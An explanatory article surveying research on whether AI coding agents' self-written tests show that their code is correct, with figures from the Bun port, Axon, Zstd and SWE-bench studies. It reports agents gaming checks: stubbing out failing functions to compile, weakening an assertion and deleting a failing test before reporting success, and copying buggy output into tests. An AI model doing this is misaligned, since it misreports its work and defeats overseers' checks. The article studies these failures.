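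Bansal and colleagues then asked 11 of the models to repair the programs. When the models knew only that a fault existed, they succeeded 58.6% of the time. When they had to write a test first and use it as a guide, the rate fell to 51.8%. Success rates for the three Gemini models fell by 16 to 22 percentage points. The other eight fell by about two points on average, though one of them, GPT-5 mini, improved by nearly eight. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

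The paper concludes that tests which miss the fault make repair worse than having no test. This is a reasonable inference, but the paper doesn't report a repair rate for those tests alone. In cases where the model's own test and an externally supplied test were both valid, repair succeeded 64.2% of the time with the model's own test and 63.9% with no test. Since valid tests made almost no difference, the bad ones probably caused the overall loss, although the cases with valid tests may also have been easier in other ways.

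The paper does not describe the model running its test and seeing the result before writing the repair, so the experiment measures the harm from trusting an unrun test. Running the test on the old code first, as the invented `kernS` agent did, should reduce that harm if the agent treats an unexpected pass as a reason to rewrite the test.

### Porting Bun under its existing tests

Running code can help an agent much more when someone else has already written the checks. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the Zig language. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 64 simultaneous Claude sessions to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The translation took 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

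Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same suite could check both the Zig and the Rust version. The tests predated the port, so their expected values were already set. The port also had a clear specification, because the Rust version was supposed to do what the Zig version did.

After translating 1,448 files, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests, which made 1.39 million checks. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

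The compiler alone was a much weaker guide. When told to get the code to compile, some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile. Sumner stopped this by changing the instructions for the separate Claude sessions that reviewed each change. Those reviewers also found memory faults in code that had compiled. The test suite could also reject working code. One test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed the test because it used less memory and read the file successfully.

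The Rust version of Bun passed every test but still had at least 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips it in release builds. One such expression performed a necessary step, so a feature for reloading web pages worked in debug builds but sometimes broke in release builds. An agent had also left a temporary value in the code that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The test suite evidently missed this because it never reached the lower limit, as real projects did.

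Nearly all of this is Sumner's own account. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model. His count covers only the regressions found by 8 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, checked one claim independently. He found the unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had begun shipping the port but doesn't show that the port is correct. Sumner also helped the agents, spending most of the 11 days reading their output and adjusting their instructions.

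### Checking a compiler against a real processor

A test suite can't cover every case, but sometimes an agent can generate new tests endlessly and get the right answers from a source it doesn't control. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, did this with Axon, a compiler that a coding agent had written under his supervision. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Lean, a proof-checking system, has verified a mathematical proof that Axon's translation preserves the program's meaning.

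The proof depends on a description of how the processor behaves, which the agent also wrote. If the description is wrong, the compiled program can give wrong answers even when the proof is valid. Rinard's system therefore generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, worked out each result from the description, ran each sequence on an actual Apple processor, and compared the results.

Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. One fault, in the description's rule for comparing decimal numbers, reversed the order of negative ones. Others made the code that prints instructions as text sometimes name the wrong register (a small storage slot in the processor). Claude Opus 4.8 received the failing examples and made five repairs, after which 4,600 new random sequences exposed no defects. Because the inputs were new, the agent couldn't have passed by fitting its repairs to the examples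 it had seen. The processor's behavior didn't depend on the agent's beliefs about how processors work, so the tests could expose mistakes in those beliefs.

Another set of tests covered the compiler's optimizations, which rewrite a program to make it faster. Each optimization must supply a certificate, a proof that its rewrite preserved the program's meaning. If a checker rejects the certificate, Axon discards the rewrite, so a rejection makes the compiled program slower but not incorrect. The tests used almost 14,000 generated programs, and the agent made 14 repairs that removed all the rejections they had found.

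Eight of those repairs changed the checker itself. It is normally a cause for alarm when an agent edits the check it is failing. Here, though, the agent also had to update the proof that the checker accepts only correct rewrites, and Lean would have rejected an invalid proof, so the agent could make the checker accept more certificates only where it could prove that doing so was safe. In two other repairs, the agent ended the rejections by making Axon skip the optimization in the cases that caused them. Rinard considers these acceptable engineering decisions. They are safe, but they also show that the number of rejections can fall without the compiler producing faster programs.

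The tests of Axon's text handling had a less independent oracle. They printed a program as text, read it back in and checked that nothing had changed. At first, all 13.8 million generated programs failed, and after four repairs 18.1 million new ones passed. But an agent had written both the printer and the reader, and this kind of test can miss a mistake that both share.

Rinard developed both Axon and the system that tested it, and the coding agent wrote the scripts that generated the tests and calculated the results. His finding that the agent did not cheat rests partly on his own reading of the repairs. Axon's language is also small, and few programs come with a formal definition of correct behaviour. Rinard has published the code, the defects and the transcripts of the repair sessions, so other researchers can check his results.

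## Why do an agent's tests agree with its mistakes?

When an agent writes both a program and its test, the two can share a mistake, as Axon's printer and reader could. If the agent misread the request, both may follow the misreading. The agent may also copy the expected value from the program's output, or choose an input for which the wrong program happens to give the right answer. If a test fails, the agent may weaken or delete it until the run passes.

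### A bug in one operator

In a September 2026 article, the programmer Dan Luu describes having OpenAI's Codex write programs for the compression format Zstd from its specification. One step in the format combines two bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, into a larger number. Many agents made the same mistake in it:

```python
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00    # right
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00    # wrong
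```

Here `byte2 << 8` multiplies byte2 by 256, and `0x7F00` is 32,512. The wrong version replaces the last addition with a bitwise OR, which lines up two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever either has a 1. This gives the same result as addition unless both numbers have a 1 in the same place, because only addition then carries a 1 to the next place.

| byte1 | byte2 | Right answer | Wrong code's answer | Test that expects the right answer | Test that expects the code's own answer |
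|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,512 | 32,512 | green | green |
| 200 | 0 | 32,712 | 32,712 | green | green |
| 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 32,512 | red | green |
| 0 | 128 | 65,280 | 65,280 | green | green |
| 255 | 255 | 98,047 | 65,535 | red | green |

For every byte2 from 0 to 127, the wrong code returns the answer for byte2 = 0. The code is right only when byte2 is 0 or 128, which covers 512 of the 65,536 possible pairs. A randomly chosen pair would expose the bug more than 99% of the time, provided the test's expected value was correct. A test with byte2 = 0, the easiest case to work out by hand, would not expose it.

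Suppose the agent chooses a good input, with byte1 = 0 and byte2 = 1, but gets the expected value by running its program. The expected value is 32,512, so the test passes. It will keep passing until somebody fixes the bug, and then fail on the correct code. Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, thinks that tests with fixed inputs and outputs encourage both people and machines to do this, because the tester is "quite likely to just encode the output of the code" and decide that it makes sense.

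An agent that believes the format requires an OR will also get 32,512 when it calculates the answer by hand, so hiding the program's output would not help. Some of Luu's agents used a solver to prove properties related to this calculation and still wrote the wrong code.

Other bugs in these runs went undetected because of the test inputs. Zstd requires a program to reverse the order of certain bits, and agents often failed to do so. Their tests missed this when the bits were a palindrome, which is the same in either direction. In one run, the agent had identified the bit order as a risk, worked out the answer separately and audited its code, but its test input was a palindrome and the bug remained. Zstd can also split data into four streams, with a table for finding each one. Some agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that confused one stream with another could still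 pass.

### Why a second test may add little

An agent can write a second test to catch bugs that the first one misses, but the second test adds little if it misses the same bugs.

Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right. For simplicity, assume that its tests always pass on correct programs and that any single test misses 24 of the 40 wrong ones. If a second test's misses are independent of the first's, it will miss 60% of those 24, leaving about 14 wrong programs that pass both tests. A third independent test would leave about 9.

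Now suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong programs come from misreadings that every test repeats, and the other 20 contain ordinary slips. Each test misses all of the misreadings and a fifth of the slips, so a single test again misses 24 wrong programs. But a second test still leaves almost 21 undetected, because it can catch only slips.

| Green tests | Wrong programs left, independent misses | Chance that a green program is right | Wrong programs left, shared misreadings | Chance that a green program is right |
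|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 71% | 24.0 | 71% |
| 2 | 14.4 | 81% | 20.8 | 74% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 87% | 20.2 | 75% |

In general, if a share *s* of wrong programs comes from mistakes that every test repeats, and each test independently misses a share *m* of the rest, the share that passes *n* tests is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m<sup>n</sup>*

In the example, *s* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.2. More tests shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the chance that a program that passes every test is right cannot exceed 75% (60 in 80). The two cases look identical after one test, but someone who assumed independence would be overconfident after a second. In practice, another test from the same model may avoid some of the misreadings, which would put the result between the two cases.

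Luu saw checks fail this way. He told one group of agents to use differential testing, which means running two implementations on the same input and comparing the results. None wrote two full implementations. Where comparing smaller parts might have caught a bug, they wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both versions. When he told agents to audit their finished code, they usually did so in the same session and often repeated their original mistake.

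### When a model sees the faulty code

An agent can usually see its program when it writes the tests. Researchers have measured the effect by showing models faulty code.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested whether four models could tell if a test's assertion was correct, given the assertion and the Java code it tested. The code came from 24 open-source projects, and half of the cases contained a fault inserted by a tool. An assertion counted as correct if it held for the original code. The table gives the share of assertions that each model accepted when it could see the whole class containing the tested function.

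| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 34% | 22% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 52% | 23% |

All four models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. The paper concludes that models judge an assertion by what the code does rather than what it should do. But the models also accepted fewer wrong assertions when the code was faulty, so faulty code may partly have made them less likely to accept any assertion. The models are now old, and none was reliable at the task even with correct code.

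The same study found that names can supply some of the missing information. The test name `shouldThrowForExistingPath` describes the intended behaviour even if the code does something else. When the researchers replaced the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

Faulty code also affects the tests that models write. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an example in which a model's test asserted that a function's result was true when the model was given the correct code, but false when it was given a faulty version. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), Huang and colleagues report that models' tests detected 13.5% of real bugs from Python projects when the prompt contained the correct code and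 7.1% when it contained the faulty code.

An agent with a faulty program has no correct version to work from, so it is more useful to compare its tests with tests written without seeing any code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) made this comparison with five newer models on three collections of short Python problems. They had models write ten solutions to each problem and kept the programs that ran without crashing but gave wrong answers. They then dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests and used the one that failed the fewest for each problem, so most of the remaining faults were subtle.

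A model's tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one of them failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a fresh session from the task description alone. The next table shows how many percentage points lower each model's detection rate was in the same conversation than in a fresh session.

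| Model | Faulty code added to a fresh session | Tests written after the code in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The losses are similar in both columns, so seeing the code seems to cause most of the loss, whether or not the code is part of the earlier conversation. Huang and colleagues even found that models were less misled by their own faulty code than by code from elsewhere. When the model could see the code, removing the task description lowered detection by only 1.9 points on average.

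The tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they were often the least likely to trigger the faulty behaviour. Tests written with the code in view must therefore have reached the fault and then expected the wrong result more often, so a poor choice of inputs does not explain the gap. The number of tests doesn't explain it either. A prompt that made Claude Haiku 4.5 question and revise its tests raised their number from 4,374 to 7,789, but they still detected fewer faults than the tests written from the description alone. Telling the models to reason step by step did not close the gap.

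Konstantinou and colleagues also tried vaguer task descriptions on one of the three collections. Tests written from these still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description with the code.

The study used only faulty programs, so it doesn't show how often tests written from the description would fail on correct code. The models could repair tests that didn't compile but couldn't revise them after a failed assertion, whereas an agent normally could. Tests written in a fresh session still missed about three quarters of the faults. A fresh session prevents a model from copying its code, but the model can still misread the description in the same way twice. Telling an agent to write its tests first does not create a fresh session, and in Luu's comparison that instruction did not help.

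### Expected values from a written requirement

Hiding the code from the model removes one source of wrong expected values, but the model must still work out the right ones. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, studied this with ten real bugs from a Java library. For each bug, they read the developers' fix and wrote a plain-language requirement for the correct behaviour. Five models then used the requirement to write oracles, small programs that compute the expected result. The models saw the function's name and form but none of its code.

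Ma and Eisty compared the models' answers with the library's and with those of a reference oracle they had written from the requirement. DeepSeek-V3 did best, agreeing with the reference oracle on 88.9% of test cases and with the library on 85.9%. Three other models also agreed with the reference oracle more often than with the library, by two to three percentage points. Gemma-3n agreed very slightly more often with the library.

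This is encouraging because it means models can often produce the right expected value with no program to copy from. But the gap between the two comparisons is little evidence of whether models copy, because these models had never seen the library's code, and the reference oracle and the library agreed on 95.8% of cases anyway. The models' accuracy also depended heavily on the bug. All five were perfect on a rule about time zones but did badly on one about choosing a number type by counting digits.

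The requirements were probably clearer than most that an agent receives, since Ma and Eisty already knew the fix when they wrote them. The study covers only ten bugs, all from one library, and the paper describes it as a pilot.

### Tests that protect a bug

A test with a wrong expected value can outlast the task the agent wrote it for. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed such tests through 145 accepted pull requests in three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They made small artificial changes to the code near each pull request, such as reversing a comparison. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to detect when shown both versions of the code.

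Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct code. After each attempt, the scaffold ran the test and returned the result. The model could revise the test until it passed and covered the changed lines, for up to six turns. Running the final test on both the faulty and the correct code gives four possible outcomes.

| Faulty code | Correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
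|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| passes | passes | Cannot tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | Is wrong about both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing optional optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the function raises this error and therefore fails on the correct function. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required an error. As with the `kernS` crash, an unexpected error could have served as a warning.

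The procedure contributed to the result. A test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault, and the model had to revise any test that failed. The tests that revealed faults were therefore all ones that still failed after six turns. The researchers kept them for the study, but existing tools would normally discard them. An agent that treats a failing test as a sign of a possible bug in the program might do better, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

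Charoosaei and colleagues then carried 2,480 faults, each paired with a generated test that enforced it, forward through later pull requests. Depending on the project, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven pairs ended with a generated test detecting the fault, and in all seven the later code had started to crash on it. The simulation put the same fault into each later version and nobody reviewed the generated tests, which makes the high survival rates less surprising.

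The developers' own tests provided some independent protection. One of them later failed on the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The faults were artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, so a stronger one might write better tests.

An old test's failure is good evidence of a regression only if whoever wrote the test established the right behaviour at the time. If an earlier agent copied the expected value from a buggy program's output, the test will fail when a later agent fixes the bug. The later agent may mistake this failure for a regression and restore the bug to make the test pass.

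### Changing the test until it passes

A failing test can also start passing because the agent changes what the test checks. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, describes a multi-agent system that wrote and repaired tests for the screens of a large business application. When a test failed, one agent revised it and another ran it again. Lee analysed 300 reports from 126 days of operation and sorted them into ten groups of related test scenarios.

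In one group, a test required a value to be exactly 5. On the fourth repair attempt, the agent replaced that assertion:

```javascript
expect(value).toBe(5)         // before
expect(value).toBeTruthy()    // after
```

The new assertion accepts any non-zero number, so if the application wrongly produced 4, the old test would fail and the new one would pass. In another group, a test of page navigation kept failing, and the agent deleted it on the seventh retry. The system then reported the work as complete, with every remaining test passing.

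Seven of the ten groups ended with all their tests passing, by the system's own measure. Lee counts only five as real successes, because one of the other two passed with a weakened assertion and the other with a deleted test. The repair agent's feedback was mainly whether the next run passed, and a run can pass with a weakened test as well as with a properly repaired one.

Changing an assertion is sometimes right, for example when developers have deliberately changed the behaviour it checks. To decide whether to change it, the agent has to know what the application is supposed to do, which it can't learn from a failed run. Lee recommends that a person approve any repair that weakens an assertion or reduces the number of tests.

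The case study covers one anonymised system. Lee classified the outcomes alone and has not published the raw logs. Two cases among ten groups are too few to estimate how often agents do this. Both cases also involve tests that the system maintained for itself, whereas an agent that tampers with tests supplied by someone else is defeating a check on its work.

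## How much does a passing self-test say about the code?

When an agent's tests share the mistakes in its code, wrong code can pass as easily as correct code. The more often this happens, the weaker a pass is as evidence that the code is correct. Researchers measure how often it happens by running hidden tests on code that has already passed the agent's own tests. This section counts code as correct if it passes the hidden tests, although those tests also contain errors.

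### The likelihood ratio

A self-test is useful only if code that passes it is more likely to be correct than the agent's code in general. The share of passing runs with correct code doesn't show this by itself. If an agent solves 90% of its tasks, about 90% of its passing runs would have correct code even if coin tosses decided the test results.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the share of right programs that end green, divided by the share of wrong programs that end green:

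likelihood ratio = P(green | right) / P(green | wrong)

A ratio of 1 means that green is equally common for right and wrong code, so it carries no information. The ratio also gives the new chance that the code is right, if one works in odds (the number of right programs for each wrong one):

odds after green = odds before × likelihood ratio

The hypothetical agent from the first section got 60 of 100 tasks right, so the odds that a given program was right were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Its tests passed on 55 of the 60 right programs (92%) and 30 of the 40 wrong ones (75%). A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.92 / 0.75, or about 1.2. This raises them to 1.83, equivalent to the 65% probability given in that section. If only 5 of the wrong programs had passed, a pass would have multiplied the odds by 7.3.

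### Ten agents building features in stages

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced a realistic benchmark of 73 features from 53 open-source projects in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. They used the projects' histories to divide the features into successive stages, 263 in total. In one example, the first stage adds a function that starts a run, the second adds a function that calls that function and waits for the run to finish, and the third lets the feature accept files.

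Before each stage, the agent received a description of the new behaviour, acceptance criteria and the required function names. It worked in one continuous session, building on its own earlier code. Hidden tests ran after every stage, but the agent never learned the results, and code that failed them stayed in place. This setup is the fourth level of delegation described earlier.

Ten agents attempted every feature. They passed 62.7% of the first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed a final set of hidden tests for the whole feature. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of features. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 44.4% for two-stage features to 1.5% for features with five or more stages.

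Most of this decline came from defects left over from earlier stages, which were involved in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so agents could often fix a mistake once they knew about it.

Their self-tests did little to help them find out. The next table compares the result of the last self-test in each stage with the result of the hidden tests for that stage's new behaviour. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by a few.

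| Last self-test | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1,023 | 918 | 52.7% |
| Red | 166 | 201 | 45.2% |
| No test run or no clear result | 137 | 185 | 43% |
| All stages | 1,326 | 1,304 | 50.4% |

About 77% of the stages with correct code ended with a passing self-test, as did about 70% of the stages with incorrect code. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1 for a pass, and it is about 0.8 for a failure. The chance that the code was correct was 50.4% before seeing the test result, 52.7% after a pass, and 45.2% after a failure.

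Self-test results were a weak signal even when agents worked on the same stage, so differences in difficulty between stages don't explain this. Wang and colleagues compared agents on the 161 stages where some finished with their own tests passing and others with them failing. On average, the code was correct in 52.9% of attempts whose self-tests passed and 47.9% of those whose self-tests failed. The strongest agents' tests were no more informative. Claude Opus 5.5's code was correct 68.6% of the time when its tests passed and 68.1% when they failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished 97.3% of stages with its tests passing but got about half of them right, so a pass did little to distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

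Three language models read the recorded runs and labelled each agent's last test result, what its checks covered and whether it noticed earlier errors, and the study used the majority label. The first author then labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on the last test result in 91.1% of cases. Random labelling errors move a likelihood ratio towards 1, but errors in a tenth of the labels could not make a strong signal look this weak. One of the three labelling models, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the ten agents, and most of the researchers work at Tencent. The hidden tests, not the labels, determined which code was right.

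### The same test after a success and after a failure

False greens made up 28.7% of green self-tests after a passed stage and 75.5% after a failed one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the self-test is least reliable right after a failure.

A passing self-test was about equally uninformative whether the agent had passed or failed the previous stage. After a passed stage, agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2% of the time overall and 71.3% of the time when their self-tests passed. After a failed stage, the rates were 22.6% and 24.5%. The likelihood ratio for a passing self-test was about 1.1 in both cases. Faulty code from the previous stage had made success less likely, and the self-tests did not reveal this.

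### Dismissed failures and thorough checks

The agents wasted most of the information in their failing test results. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, they attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present. That explanation is sometimes correct, because old projects have failing tests, and the code was correct in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failure. It is also easy to check by running the same test on the code from before the stage began, but the agents had done so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

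Agents' code was more often correct when their checks exercised every acceptance criterion, as they did in 68.4% of stages. These stages were correct 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks exercised only some criteria. Within the same stage, the gap was about 12 percentage points, more than twice the gap between passing and failing self-tests. Whether the checks covered every criterion was therefore a better sign of correct code than whether they passed. This may partly be because an agent that reads the requirements carefully writes both better code and broader tests.

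Even so, 45% of the stages with complete checks were wrong. In 62% of those failures, the agent had also failed an earlier stage without noticing, and agents rarely retested earlier stages. Wang and colleagues also examined 239 failed stages with no earlier unnoticed failure, where the agent had tested every criterion and its final tests had passed. In 54.4% of them, the logic was wrong or the agent had misread the specification, and in 24.3% it had missed a case or built only part of the feature.

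The agent could have learned the requirements behind these failures from the specifications or the existing code. The first author checked 60 of the 239 stages and traced the first failed expectation in each to its source. The specifications stated that expectation outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

In 228 of the 1,304 wrong stages, the hidden tests didn't compile against the agent's code, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong type. The current specification listed 44.1% of the missing names, and an earlier one listed another 30.5%. An agent's own tests can't easily catch this mistake, because they call each function by whatever name the agent gave it.

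### A more informative green

A passing test was much stronger evidence of correct code in an experiment on bug repair. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed and Shinnar (2025) used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, the fixed-step agent Agentless wrote a patch, and a separate system, e-Otter++, wrote a test to reproduce the bug. They accepted the patch if the test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code.

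With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed, but 58 of them (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. The researchers call this test overfitting, meaning that a patch passes a particular test without fixing the general problem.

The 22% false-green rate partly reflects how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches were wrong to begin with. They were right on only 229 of the 449 tasks, which happens to equal the total number of patches accepted. The tests accepted 179 of the 229 right patches (78%) and 50 of the 220 wrong ones (23%). Right patches were therefore 3.4 times as likely to pass as wrong ones (the likelihood ratio), and a green result raised the chance that the code was right from 51% to 78%.

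Agents in the feature benchmark also had a base rate of about 50%, so the base rate can't explain why their passing tests were so much weaker as evidence of correct code. The type of task probably explains part of the difference. When an agent is fixing a reported bug, a test's failure on the old code is evidence that the test reaches the faulty behaviour. When an agent is adding a new function, any test that calls it fails beforehand because the function doesn't exist, even if the test expects the wrong value.

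New features also have more ways to fail. The median task in the original SWE-bench has one fail-to-pass test, while developers in the feature benchmark typically changed 416 lines of test code per stage. The agent fails the whole stage if it misses one requirement, even if its tests correctly verified the others.

The tests also came from different sources. In the bug experiment, a separate system wrote the tests, and the 78% figure comes from running them on patches that had not yet been revised to pass. In the feature benchmark, the agents could keep editing both their code and their tests until the tests passed, so passing results are common for both correct and incorrect code. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

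The tests in the bug experiment were often wrong. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that e-Otter++ wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix for 63.0% of these tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51.4% with GPT-4o. Even so, tests from such a system can evidently be useful for sorting patches.

### Revising until the test passes

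Ahmed and Shinnar also took the 220 cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test had not gone from failing before the patch to passing after it, and let the model revise the code or the test up to 15 times. The model achieved that change in 22 cases, but 14 of those patches failed the hidden tests.

Only about a third of the patches that passed their self-tests after revision were correct, compared with 78% of those that passed the first time, but the later cases were also harder. Of the 220 patches, 50 (23%) had been correct before any revision. Passing after revision therefore still seems to have been weak evidence that the code was correct, although 22 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

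In one of the 22 cases, a user had complained that the astronomy library Astropy handled quotation marks inconsistently. The model's revised patch called the text-replacement function three times, apparently only to pass the generated test. When the generated test was hidden from the model during revision, the model passed it less often, in 14 cases, but 8 of those patches still failed the hidden tests.

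Better expected values would prevent many of these failures, but not all. When Ahmed and Shinnar let the models use the developers' own fail-to-pass tests, some patches that passed those tests still broke behaviour that the remaining hidden tests checked. This happened with 5.8% of the passing patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3% of those from GPT-4o.

### What a high success rate can hide

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied more recent agents repairing bugs. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, recovered intermediate patches and ran the hidden tests on them. For 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, they classified the agent's first passing test run by which tests it included.

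| Tests behind the first green | Share of runs | Patch right |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that would hold the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests in the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of the agent's own | 5% | 60% |
| Unclear, mostly in SymPy | 22% | 70% |

Patches were correct more often when the agent ran the most relevant tests, but 28% of those patches were still wrong. The agent had only the old version of the relevant test file, without the tests that the developers added for the bug. Some of the 12-point difference may reflect easier tasks, where the right file is easier to find. When Yang and colleagues tried counting a passing run only if the tests' names matched the edited files, the agent solved no more tasks.

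Overall, the code was right about 70% of the time when the agent's self-tests first passed, compared with 52.7% in the feature benchmark. But the same agent's finished patches were right on 66% to 75% of tasks, depending on the set, so a passing self-test seems to have added little to what one could guess from the agent's record. The comparison is rough because the agent sometimes changed its patch after the first pass, and it may have checked its work by other means in runs with no recognised pass.

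After its first passing self-test, the agent ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests and cleanup. These commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of the runs, the agent then submitted the same patch it had when the test first passed. When the researchers asked at that point whether it would submit immediately, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it continued, the patch was already correct.

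Whether an agent should stop on green depends on what it would have done next. If a stopping rule applies in a share *r* of runs, the agent would later have changed its patch in a share *u* of those, and the changes would have repaired a net share *δ* of the changed patches, then

change in success rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

With Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, a rule that stopped the agent after two passing self-tests on the same patch applied in 88% of runs. Without the rule, the agent would have changed 40% of those patches, repairing a net 8% of the ones it changed. Stopping therefore lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points (0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08) and cut cost by 54%. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent would have changed only 10% of the patches, and stopping lowered the success rate by 0.3 points.

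Stopping when a self-test passes can therefore lose few correct patches even if the passes are unreliable. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing self-test had one on a wrong patch, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one. Stopping at most of these false passes would lose nothing because the agent would have failed anyway. A replication with 386 new runs cut the cost by 23% and lost 1.0 point, but it was too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. All eight models were open models, run with extended reasoning turned off where possible, so stronger agents might make better use of the time after a passing self-test.

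### Comparing the settings

The next table puts the results together. The likelihood ratio for Qwen3.6-27B is only a rough figure, for the reasons just given.

| Setting | Right overall | Right after green | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all stages | 50.4% | 52.7% | 1.1 |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% | 1.1 |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% | 1.1 |
| Ahmed and Shinnar, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 78% | 3.4 |
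| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | 66–75% | about 70% | near 1 |

When a self-test passed, the code was correct about 70% of the time for Qwen3.6-27B and for the feature-building agents after a passed stage, mainly because those agents usually wrote correct code anyway. An informative test can also look bad in a hard setting. Suppose a test were 3.4 times as likely to pass correct code as wrong code. After a failed stage, a pass would raise the chance that the code was correct from 23% to about 50%, so about half the passes would still be false, even though the test was much better than the agents' own. After a passed stage, a pass on the same test would raise the chance from 70% to about 89%.

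Many papers report only how often accepted patches are right. *Otter* (2025) filtered patches with tests written from the issue before any fix existed. Of the patches that passed, 65% to 92% were right, depending on which agent wrote the patches. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on SWT-Bench in which only 47.8% of the accepted patches were right, and the tests rejected 80% of the right ones. Readers can't tell from either result how informative the tests were unless they also know how many patches were right before filtering. Wu and colleagues therefore decline to combine such rates into one estimate.

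Their audit also describes a stricter comparison called SWEPatchTest, which runs generated tests on a pool of correct and incorrect patches for each of 619 bugs. The best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix for 59.3% of the bugs. Its tests also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.2% of the bugs. That standard gets harder to meet as the pool grows, so the 9.2% figure doesn't give a general failure rate, but it does show that reproducing a bug is much easier than telling a real fix from a plausible but incorrect one.

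### What a passing test was evidence of

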